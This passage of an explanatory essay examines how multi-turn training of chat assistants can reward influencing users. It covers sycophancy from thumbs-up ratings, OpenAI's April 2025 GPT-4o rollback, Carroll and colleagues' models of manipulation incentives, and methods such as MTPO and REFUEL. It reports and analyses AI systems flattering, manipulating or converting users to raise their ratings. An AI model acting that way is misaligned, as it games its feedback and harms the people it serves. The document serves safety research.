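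To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the sacrifice lowers the first learner's score relative to the others. In the cooperation game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain training, although populations of ten with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

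In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in readers under population-based training, and it hampered learning under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable there because the copies of the simulation drift apart. Once each network has changed its own readers, a good recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in another. Conversations also diverge quickly, so moving a chat model between users would probably cause the same problem.

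### Good moods and thumbs-up

None of these experiments involved a language model, so applying their results to chat assistants requires inference. A correlation like the one that misled Q-learning could plausibly arise in absolute ratings, such as a thumbs-up, because the user's mood when rating a response may depend on the model's earlier responses.

Suppose users in a neutral mood give a thumbs-up to 60% of direct responses and 50% of flattering ones, and flattery in the previous turn raises either rate by 30 percentage points. A model that always flatters then gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that is always direct. A reward model fitted to the pooled ratings could score flattering responses higher, although users in any given mood prefer direct ones. Training with γ at 0 would then teach the policy to flatter, because the reward model credits the present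 response with the benefit of past flattery.

A reward model that reads the whole history could avoid this error. It could learn that earlier flattery raises the rating of any response, and this increase would no longer affect which response scores higher. The learner in Krueger and colleagues' game could not do this because it could not observe its previous choice. But if flattering responses almost always follow flattering histories, the effect of the current response is hard to separate from the effect of the earlier flattery. Some of the user's mood may also come from a previous conversation that isn't in the history.

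Comparing two responses to the same history avoids the problem more reliably. A good mood that raises both scores equally cancels out, as does the history-dependent amount *f*(*x*). In the example, a flattered user would give a thumbs-up to 90% of direct responses and 80% of flattering ones, so direct responses would still score ten percentage points higher.

The bonus does not cancel out if earlier responses have changed what the user likes. If a flattered user comes to expect praise, earlier flattery might add 30 points to another flattering response but only 10 to a direct one. The flattering response would then lead by 80% to 70%, and training on comparisons would teach the model to keep flattering such users. The response that changed the user's taste would still get no credit for that change.

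### Raters who talk to the model

InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged responses to requests that other people had written. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold the conversations themselves. When collecting data on helpfulness, they showed the worker two responses at each turn. The worker chose the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons, and by the later ones, the model's earlier responses might have flattered or annoyed the worker.

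The paper describes a whole conversation as one reinforcement learning trajectory, but in the procedure it lists, each response receives only its own score, as in InstructGPT's training. The reward model learned from comparisons between responses to the same conversation history, so the effect of a worker's general good mood should have cancelled out.

A change in the workers' tastes could still have affected the data. Bai and colleagues kept working with a selected group of crowdworkers throughout the project, so some raters talked to several successive models. The gaps between models were smaller in a later round of comparisons than in an earlier one. Bai and colleagues suggest that workers' expectations may have changed, because they had by then spent most of their time with better models. The paper does not test this explanation, and it also lists changes in the group of workers and in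 how the models generated text as possible reasons.

Which response a conversation continues from also affects what a model can learn about later turns. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two responses. These conversations got worse as they went on, so after the first turn the models had no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, often advising the user to seek therapy. The workers' earlier choices had changed the later training data, although no response earned reward for causing that change.

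Bai and colleagues' method for comparing models partly resembles context swapping. A crowdworker talks to two models at once. Each model writes one candidate response per turn, and the response the worker prefers becomes part of the shared history. If one model puts the worker in a generous mood, both models benefit equally on the next turn. Both also face the same history at every turn, which avoids the divergence that spoiled context swapping in the news simulation. This should hide most of the incentive to improve the worker's mood, but a model could still gain by getting the worker to prefer its own style.

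### Retraining and the longest metric

Over about five weeks, Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week, each time adding comparisons from conversations with recent versions. Older versions could therefore influence the people and conversations that newer versions learned from. This feedback loop doesn't reward a model for influencing future raters as long as each response is credited only with its own comparison. Flattery could still increase from one version to the next, because a version that flatters might attract ratings that favour flattery.

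Retraining has a different effect if the measure being predicted depends on later turns. For this reason, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is often unclear whether a system is truly myopic. Its example is a video recommender that always shows the video with the highest predicted session watch time, which YouTube was optimising in 2016. Each recommendation looks like a separate decision, but session watch time also depends on what the system recommends afterwards.

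If the company keeps deploying this recommender, recording how long sessions last and updating the predictions, it runs the kind of loop that Jiang and colleagues built deliberately for their negotiating assistants. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop eventually reaches the same policy as training over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues' argument implies that a company could build such a loop without intending to. They suggest that the system's effective horizon is the longest horizon among the metrics it optimises. They caution that good long-term predictions are hard to obtain in practice and that users' behaviour keeps changing. Recommenders also filter and re-rank their choices for variety, which may weaken the effect.

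By this reasoning, an assistant repeatedly retrained on comparisons of single responses would keep a horizon of one response. Retraining it on predictions of whether the user will return the next day would extend the horizon to at least a day, even if each update still concerned a single response.

### Choosing the version users like

A company that releases the most popular of several models is running an outer loop much like population-based training. Suppose it runs a week-long A/B test, giving each candidate to a different group of users, and keeps the one with the best ratings and the most returning users. Even if each candidate learned only from ratings of single responses, one that happens to make users more generous or more attached has an advantage in the test. Each group stays with one model, so the effects of that model's earlier responses on users' later behavior count toward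 its own results.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, shows how strongly user approval can influence such a choice. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

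User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In A/B tests before the full release, a small number of users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

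*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes the selection in more detail. Engineers created many versions of the update and chose a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the newspaper that in the A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success.

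A return rate reflects effects well beyond a single response, and it can't show whether people come back because an assistant is useful or because they have become attached to it. When OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day.

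The April update is good evidence that selecting for user approval can favour sycophancy, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o had learned to flatter users early in a conversation to get better ratings later. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning in which the model writes responses to a prompt and reward signals rate each one. Agreeable responses often please people immediately, so the ratings of those responses alone could explain the behaviour.

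The A/B tests measured later behaviour, but they compared only a handful of finished models. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In the cooperation game, population-based training needed large populations and frequent selection to overcome the learners' own training. Choosing among a few candidates a few times could favour a manipulative tendency that a model already had, but it seems unlikely to produce an elaborate strategy for managing users over many turns.

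OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A longer-term measure could penalise flattery that users come to regret. If it became part of the training reward, it would also credit a response for making users more satisfied later by any means, including changing what satisfies them.

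## Telling steering from help, and how the length of the training horizon matters

A tutor who answers a question with another question is steering the student, and so is a therapist who gets a patient to doubt a habit of thought. Both choose their words to affect what the other person will later say, believe or approve of. As the café examples showed, a training rule that adds up later ratings rewards both helpful and harmful steering. Telling the two apart requires a fuller description of the rater, who may rate the same response differently after an hour with the assistant.

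Carroll and colleagues, whose paper also contains the argument about video recommenders, built a formal model for this purpose. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard reinforcement learning model, in which a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. An MDP normally has one fixed reward function, but their version, the dynamic reward MDP, has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the user might be in. (This θ is unrelated to the policy parameters θ used earlier.) The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the user evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and those actions can change it.

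A reward function in this model can also evaluate what happens while the user is in another state. People make such judgements in ordinary life, as when someone sober asks a friend to keep his car keys from him once he is drunk, whatever he says then.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or to do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Carroll and colleagues spell out the payoffs for a second story that they describe as mathematically identical, so the numbers for Bob are:

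| Evaluation by | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a believer, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by both sets of evaluations.

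Suppose training adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, in whatever state he is in at the time. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90. Training for the highest total therefore favours converting Bob if it counts three or more steps. If the interaction has no fixed end and training discounts later ratings by a factor of γ per step, converting him gives the higher total when γ is above 0.55.

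Three definitions make this precise. The *natural evolution* of Bob's evaluations is the course they would take, allowing for chance, if the system always did nothing. A policy *influences* his evaluations if it gives them a different course:

$$P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots \mid \pi_{\text{do nothing}})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user's evaluations. If some optimal policy didn't influence Bob's ratings, training could settle on that one and do just as well on the objective. The sum of Bob's ratings creates an influence incentive over three steps but not over two.

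The definition of an influence incentive doesn't depend on why a policy is optimal. An objective that rewarded a system only for acting at random would still create an influence incentive if the random actions happened to change people. Earlier researchers had mostly used a narrower definition that excludes such side effects. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader one because side effects on people can be harmful.

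### A rater who becomes more generous

Some steering is objectionable by both the user's original preferences and the influenced ones. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the user at first gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for exerting its influence. After the influence has worked, the user gives 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for exerting influence. The user prefers that the system do nothing by 5 points in either state. But influencing the user and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25 points, while doing nothing twice earns only 10.

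As with the empty reassurance about the lease, training favors influence when γ exceeds 0.25. The user rates everything 20 points higher but doesn't come to like the influence better than the alternative.

Carroll and colleagues would respect the person's judgement, which is against the influence both before and after it occurs, though they consider the objection that a person who is happier with everything is better off. This objection is even weaker for chatbot ratings, since a higher rating may only mean that the rater has become more lenient. Both versions of the user here agree with a critic of the influence, so the critic doesn't have to argue, as in Bob's case, that natural Bob's view should prevail over influenced Bob's.

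### What a longer horizon changes

The horizon of an objective is the number of steps whose rewards count towards it. Earlier researchers gave conflicting advice about how long it should be. Some wanted to keep systems short-sighted to avoid influence, others gave examples of influence with a horizon of one step, and one suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. According to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers were describing three separate effects.

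A longer training horizon lets a policy learn more kinds of influence, both helpful and manipulative. If teaching a difficult idea or wearing down a belief takes ten turns, a policy trained on five-turn episodes never completes either, so it can't learn to do so from the results.

A longer horizon also gives the system time to recover the reward it loses by influencing the user. Converting Bob puts the system 110 points behind on the first step, but it gains 90 on each later one. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this to a restricted class of cases. The user has two possible ways of evaluating things, starts with the original one, and rates each step using whichever they hold at the time. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and nothing happens by chance. The system can change the user only by taking a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent.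 If some policy earns more per step after the change, on average over the long run, than any policy that leaves the user unchanged, then every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is long enough.

This is because bringing about the change loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain from it grows with the horizon. An average gain of ε per step adds up to roughly εH over H steps, which exceeds any fixed loss once H is large enough. Bob's story doesn't strictly meet the conditions, since he recovers when the system does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies because the system has no incentive to stop.

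The theorem doesn't specify how long a training horizon is long enough, and the required length could be far longer than any conversation. It concerns optimal policies, which a real training run may never produce. It also applies to good influence, such as a tutor's influence on a student who starts to enjoy the lessons once they make sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that the incentive depends on how easily a system can change people. If changing them is too hard, the system has nothing to gain from trying.

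A longer horizon can also weaken the incentive to influence users, because the reward then includes more of the delayed harms of that influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. A user engages more with clickbait than with ordinary news, but then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and engages less. With a horizon of one step, the best policy is to serve clickbait. With a horizon of two, the best policy is to serve news first and clickbait on the last step, since nothing after that counts. A system that replans at every step with a horizon of two or more never reaches the last step of its plan, so it keeps serving news. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

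When a chat assistant is trained on whole conversations, its final response corresponds to that last step. Training doesn't count harm that appears only after the user leaves, unless the rater foresees it.

A longer training horizon corrects the clickbait policy only because disillusioned users engage less. It doesn't help Bob, because he is delighted with the conspiracy theories by the third step and stays delighted.

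The effects can also follow one another as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as its appeal wears off.

| Horizon (steps) | Total with influence | Total doing nothing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | do nothing |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | do nothing |
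| 6 | 10 | 6 | influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | do nothing |

With a horizon of one step, the system can't yet change the user. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would create an influence incentive here, and lengthening it to 20 would remove it. A real system has many ways to influence people, each with its own thresholds, so a change in horizon that removes the incentive for clickbait might create one for getting users addicted. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive.

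### Whose evaluation counts

So far, each step's score has been the user's rating at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call the *real-time* objective. Other objectives judge every step by the user's standards at the start (*initial*) or at the end (*final*), or count only the current user's rating of the next step (*myopic*). These objectives give different totals for Bob, who starts in his natural state. The totals cover three steps, except in the last row, which covers one.

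| Objective | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| real-time | 100 | 30 | convert Bob |
| final | 300 | 30 | convert Bob |
| initial | −300 | 30 | leave him alone |
| myopic | −100 | 10 | leave him alone |

The final objective is appealing because people often understand an experience better in hindsight. But it removes even the initial penalty for converting Bob, because the converted Bob also approves of that step when he looks back. Conversion is therefore optimal even with a horizon of one.

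The initial objective removes the reward for making a rater more generous, but it can also reward keeping people as they are. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his evaluations, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Updating the record from time to time may not help, because if Bob is still a believer, his new evaluations will favor the same policy. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Training on long simulated conversations then rewards the chatbot for encouraging those patterns, although Charlie might otherwise have come to question them.

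Optimizing the initial objective can even move people away from the evaluations it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates each step at −10 points.

Under the myopic objective, the system does not steer natural Bob, but it serves clickbait and keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. The flattered user who had come to expect praise was in the same position as the Bob who already believes.

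Carroll and colleagues compare the standard preference training of language models to both the final and the myopic objective, depending on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, training resembles the final objective, because the labeler judges the text after reading all of it, when it may already have affected their opinion. Training then rewards responses that win the labeler over by flattery, by sounding authoritative or by hiding information. Carroll and colleagues admit that this comparison stretches the idea of changing preferences and assumes that labelers come to each response in the same frame of mind. If each response is a step, training counts only the next response's score, which is the myopic objective. InstructGPT's training fits both descriptions because it takes into account the whole of each response but not the responses that follow.

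They also classify some multi-turn set-ups. If users rate every response during a conversation and training maximises the sum, the objective resembles the real-time objective. A single rating at the end resembles the final objective. Applying a reward model of what a user wanted beforehand throughout long simulated conversations resembles the initial objective. In each case, the incentive is to influence whoever supplies the ratings. If outside annotators rate transcripts, the policy gains directly from impressing them, and it gains from influencing the user only as far as that helps to impress the annotators.

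### A tutor, a therapist and a salesperson

By Carroll and colleagues' definition, a successful tutor influences the student, because without the lessons the student would have kept evaluating things differently. Therapists and salespeople influence people too. Any objective that can only be maximised by changing people therefore creates an influence incentive, and the presence of that incentive is not by itself a reason to object.

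In a second example with the same payoffs as Bob's, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. When she is tired, she values the nudge at −100, but when she is energised, she values it at 100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the payoffs can give both answers, because the payoffs are the same. Carroll and colleagues accept in principle the objection that the payoffs must then be incomplete and that the developer should have found out more about what Bob and Diana want. But they think it would be very hard in practice to get everything relevant from people and express it as rewards.

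In the therapist example, Charlie may believe his unhealthy thoughts but have come to therapy because he wants to think differently. The model can represent this preference about his own future preferences only indirectly, through how he rates the therapist's actions. Carroll and colleagues list this as one of the model's limitations.

Whether a salesperson is manipulating a customer depends largely on how they make the sale. Suppose one seller truthfully explains why a coffee machine would suit a customer's café, and another makes a customer feel guilty for taking up so much of the seller's time. Both customers buy the machine and are pleased with it. If their ratings match from turn to turn, the two sales look alike in the training data, although only the second involved manipulation.

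### What counts as doing nothing

All of these definitions compare a policy with doing nothing, but it isn't obvious what doing nothing means for a chatbot. It could mean silence, a refusal, a bland answer, or a world in which the user had asked a friend instead. Even silence can affect someone in distress. The choice of baseline also affects which responses count as influence. If the baseline is silence, a warning that changes the user's mind about a bad lease counts as influence, but agreeing with a user's mistaken belief may not, because the belief stays the same.

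Carroll and colleagues reply that other AI safety work makes the same assumption, which is still useful for theoretical analysis. Where doing nothing is especially hard to define, they see more reason to be careful about influence. They also point to social media research that has compared recommenders with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. Their own clickbait example treats showing news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

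This supports using the definitions in proofs, but an experimenter still needs to know what to measure. It is more practical to compare two trained policies, one that received credit for later ratings and one that did not. The comparison shows what the credit changed, but not whether the policy trained without it was already influencing people.

### Intent, covertness and endorsement

Other accounts look at how the influence comes about. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent became important in Europe because the EU's AI Act concerns manipulative techniques used "purposefully". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) discusses a definition of intent that fits software, under which a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about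 how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition excludes systems that manipulate only incidentally.

That exclusion is a problem for a trained chatbot. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior came before high ratings, so a policy could learn to flatter early in a conversation without any planning about the user. The training would contain an incentive to influence the user, who would be just as badly off even though the model lacked intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent based on the designers' aims, the product's purpose or the user's aims, or asking instead whether the effect was foreseeable, as negligence law does. A developer who trains on the sum of users' ratings can foresee that the sum will rise if users become more generous. The paper also notes that trivial harms can accumulate, from laundry left undone one evening to years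 lost to scrolling.

The most influential view treats manipulation as hidden influence. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman accept covertness as a useful proxy but not as the defining feature, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target recognizes it. A test for covertness can also mistake help for manipulation, since a tutor seldom explains the purpose of each question.

Another approach is to judge influence by whether the person endorses it. Carroll and colleagues trace this idea through the philosophical debate on nudging, which means arranging choices so that people tend to pick a certain option. Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges themselves better off. By that standard, converting Bob is legitimate. Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have produced the favourable judgement, and asked for the person's agreement both before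 and after the nudge.

Carroll and colleagues extend this condition to whole policies. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it does at least as well as doing nothing, judged by any preferences the user could come to hold. The condition allows some steering even when a person's possible selves disagree. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but both agree with present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either choice.

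The condition rules out both converting Bob and nudging Diana. Pettigrew's version may be more favorable to the trainer, because it uses a person's overall judgement, which gives some weight to how they see things at other times. A tired Diana who wants to get fit could agree to the nudge under that version.

Conversation ratings don't include the evaluations needed for this kind of test. When a user rates each response as it arrives, earlier responses may have already changed their views, so the data never include natural Bob's opinion of the third step. To get that opinion, a developer would have to ask him before the conversation starts.

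## Methods that train on whole conversations

If a user asks for help with a café's costs and the assistant asks about the rent, the value of that question depends on the user's answer and how well the assistant uses it. A rater who sees only the question knows neither. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) use this problem to argue for rating whole conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Users usually want a direct answer, so a rater who compares single responses has some reason to prefer one, even when the assistant knows too little to answer well. Such ratings could teach a model to answer too soon.

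Assistants do have this fault. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models made wrong assumptions about details that users had left out early in a conversation, and an analysis in which users corrected or interrupted AI assistants 44% of the time. Neither finding shows that per-response ratings cause the fault, since a model could also learn it by imitating texts in which people answer straight away.

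Training on single responses has another drawback when the conversation histories come from a dataset. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that another model wrote the earlier responses in those histories. A policy that asked better questions would get different messages from its users, but it never trains on the conversations that its own questions would produce.

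Training on whole conversations addresses both problems because the policy works from histories it generated itself, and its early responses get credit for how the conversation turns out. This credit also makes a cross-turn incentive possible, so what the policy learns depends heavily on who supplies the score.

### Two conversations and one comparison

Lang and colleagues developed a method called Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which needs no ratings of single responses. Training repeats these steps:

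1. Draw a starting point, such as a topic to teach, and let the policy hold two complete conversations from it with a simulated user.
2. Pass both conversations to a preference model, which estimates the probability that a judge would prefer one to the other.
3. Estimate a value for each response, based on how often conversations that continue from it would win such a comparison.
4. Subtract the average value at that point in the conversation, and make responses with a positive result more likely.
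5. Start again with the updated policy, which now competes against its new self.

The value in step 3 carries the later consequences back to the response. For history $x_t$ and response $y_t$ it is

$$Q(x_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(x_{\text{end}} \succ \pi) - \alpha \sum_{s \ge t} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)[x_s] \;\Big|\; x_t, y_t\Big]$$

Here $x_{\text{end}}$ is the finished conversation, and $P(x_{\text{end}} \succ \pi)$ is the probability that a judge prefers it to a fresh conversation by the same policy. The sum is a penalty, weighted by α, for departing from a fixed reference policy μ during the rest of the conversation.

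Suppose the policy opens the café conversation with the question about rent 25% of the time and with a guess 75%. Conversations that open with the question beat the policy's typical conversation in 65% of comparisons, and those that open with a guess win 45%. Without the penalty, the average value is 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5, as it must be when a policy competes with itself from the same start. The question's value is 0.15 above the average and the guess's is 0.05 below it, so training makes the question more likely, although nobody has rated the question itself.

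In the idealised version of the method, the new policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_k(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q(x, y)}$$

The index *k* counts rounds of training, and η is the learning rate. With η at 2 and no regularization toward the reference policy, one round would raise the probability that the model asks the question from 25% to 33%.

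The rival conversation always begins at the starting point, even when the response being evaluated comes late. If the user has already lost patience by the sixth turn, every possible response at that turn can have a value well below 0.5. The values therefore put different histories on one scale, which comparisons between responses to the same history cannot do.

The method looks for a policy that holds up against every rival:

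$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is the policy whose lowest win rate against any policy is as high as possible. Every policy has a 50% win rate against itself, so the lowest can't be above 50%. If it equals 50%, no other policy beats this one more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

An equilibrium can exist even when a judge's preferences can't be ranked. A judge might prefer brisk conversations to chatty ones, chatty ones to conversations full of questions, and conversations full of questions to brisk ones. A Bradley-Terry reward model can't represent this cycle because it gives each conversation a single score, but some mixture of the three styles will still win at least half the time against each of them.

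Lang and colleagues prove that, with the penalty included, the policy's distance from a unique equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The proof assumes that training uses the exact value of every response at every history. Their language-model version uses estimates from a second network and drops a term that keeps successive policies close, so the proof doesn't guarantee that this version converges.

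### A teacher, a student and a judge

To test the method, Lang and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher doesn't know at the start. The team used Google's Gemini Ultra to generate example conversations, then trained two T5 models to imitate them, one as the teacher and the other as the student. Both models had 770 million or 3 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The team then trained only the teacher on preferences.

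Gemini Ultra also compared pairs of conversations to supply the preferences. Its instructions described a good teacher as clear, enthusiastic and open to questions, and a good conversation as one in which students feel comfortable asking for clarification and challenging ideas. The instructions treated these qualities as separate from whether the student understood the topic. The teacher therefore earned reward partly for how the student behaved, which is a clear case of steering. This steering seems helpful, but the experiment didn't measure what the student learned.

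The team compared MTPO with several other ways of training the teacher. Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons of whole conversations and rewards the policy with that model's score for the finished conversation. The two single-turn methods compare two responses to the same history. In one, a language model judged the responses by their effect on the overall conversation. In the other, the team continued the conversation from each response to its end and compared the results.

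So both single-turn methods used labels that took later turns into account. Both resemble the setup that Knox and colleagues describe, in which the rater uses foresight when comparing responses and training then reinforces one response at a time. The experiment tested whether foresight in the labels works as well as assigning credit based on the finished conversation.

The table shows how often a judge preferred the first method of each pair. MTPO-τ, a variant in which the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy, did slightly better than plain MTPO. Gemini Ultra judged only the main methods, while Flan-T5 XL, a smaller language model, judged a wider set.

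| Comparison | Flan-T5 XL | Gemini Ultra, 770M models | Gemini Ultra, 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ against imitation only | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF, labels from expected effect | 65% | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF, labels from continued conversations | 63% | – | – |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 59% | 71% | 86% |
| multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF, labels from expected effect | 60% | 55% | 82% |

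(The range of 93–95% reflects an inconsistency in the paper, which reports 95.1% for MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF and 6.9% for the reverse comparison. The two should add up to 100%.)

Whole-conversation training won all of these comparisons, but by very different margins. The two methods in the last row both use RLHF and differ mainly in whether the labels and credit apply to one response or the whole conversation. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the smaller model trained on whole conversations won only 55% of the time, so most of MTPO-τ's lead at that size came from other features of the method.

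Lang and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weaker single-turn results. First, the effect of one response on a conversation is hard to judge. Second, labels go out of date as the policy changes, because they are based on how one version of it would continue the conversation. Third, comparing two responses to the same history doesn't show how that history compares with others the conversation could have reached. Jiang and colleagues' learned forecast has the same problem with outdated labels, so their method keeps collecting new conversations.

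In the experiment, a language model played the student and other language models did the judging, with no people involved. The win rates therefore measure how often those judges preferred each method. Later work used larger models and, in a few cases, tested the results on people.

### Trying out what follows a response

Another way to credit a response with its consequences is to simulate them, as *CollabLLM* (Wu et al., 2025) does. For each candidate response, the model and a simulated user generate several continuations of the conversation, each a few turns long. The candidate's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations, based on task success, efficiency and interactivity. Each update still trains on a single response, as in per-response training, but the reward also reflects how the conversation might continue. In the paper's study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose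 by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%.

REFUEL, a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, uses simulated continuations to compare two responses. Suh and colleagues summarise its rule as fitting the change in the policy to the difference in the two responses' estimated future reward. Write $y$ and $y'$ for two responses to history $x$, and $\hat{Q}$ for the total reward observed after each. Training adjusts the new policy until

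$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right) \approx \hat{Q}(x, y) - \hat{Q}(x, y')$$

In the café-costs example, the total reward for asking was 0.3 higher than for guessing, so with η at 1 the rule multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. Gao and colleagues reported that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in long conversations with a simulated user.

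Both methods reward a response based on what tends to happen after it, so a compliment can earn reward merely by making the simulated user easier to satisfy. The model gains less from compliments when the score depends on whether a finished document meets the user's goal than when it depends on how the user says they felt.

### The same credit for every response

*UserRL*, in which assigning credit without counting later success led to collapse, also compared several rules that counted it. Qian and colleagues separated the choice of how to combine a conversation's rewards into one score from the choice of how to divide credit among the responses.

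For the score, they either added up the rewards or discounted them by how late they arrived:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \qquad\qquad R_{\text{discounted}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

Discounting from the start of the conversation rewards a policy for succeeding quickly. With γ at 0.9, a success worth 1 point counts as 0.81 in the third turn and 0.66 in the fifth. In the credit formula discussed earlier, γ instead set how much of a later rating counted toward an earlier response.

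The researchers tried three ways of dividing credit among the responses in a conversation. They gave every response equal credit, credited each with the discounted rewards still to come, or rescaled each response's own reward so that a turn with no reward still counted. The policies were Qwen3 models, and the researchers averaged results over eight kinds of task, three of which they had kept out of training.

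Equal credit combined with the discounted score worked best. It averaged 0.565 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.527 with the 4-billion-parameter one, while equal credit with a plain sum averaged 0.508 and 0.466. Changing how the credit was divided made less difference, as the two alternatives scored 0.554 and 0.534 with the larger model. Qian and colleagues conclude that the choice of conversation score matters more than fine distinctions between turns.

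The best-performing rule is simple, but it doesn't try to identify which response caused the success. Idle praise could therefore receive some of the credit, but it had little chance to raise the rewards in these tasks because most of the rewards came from rules that checked progress, such as whether the assistant chose the right travel option.

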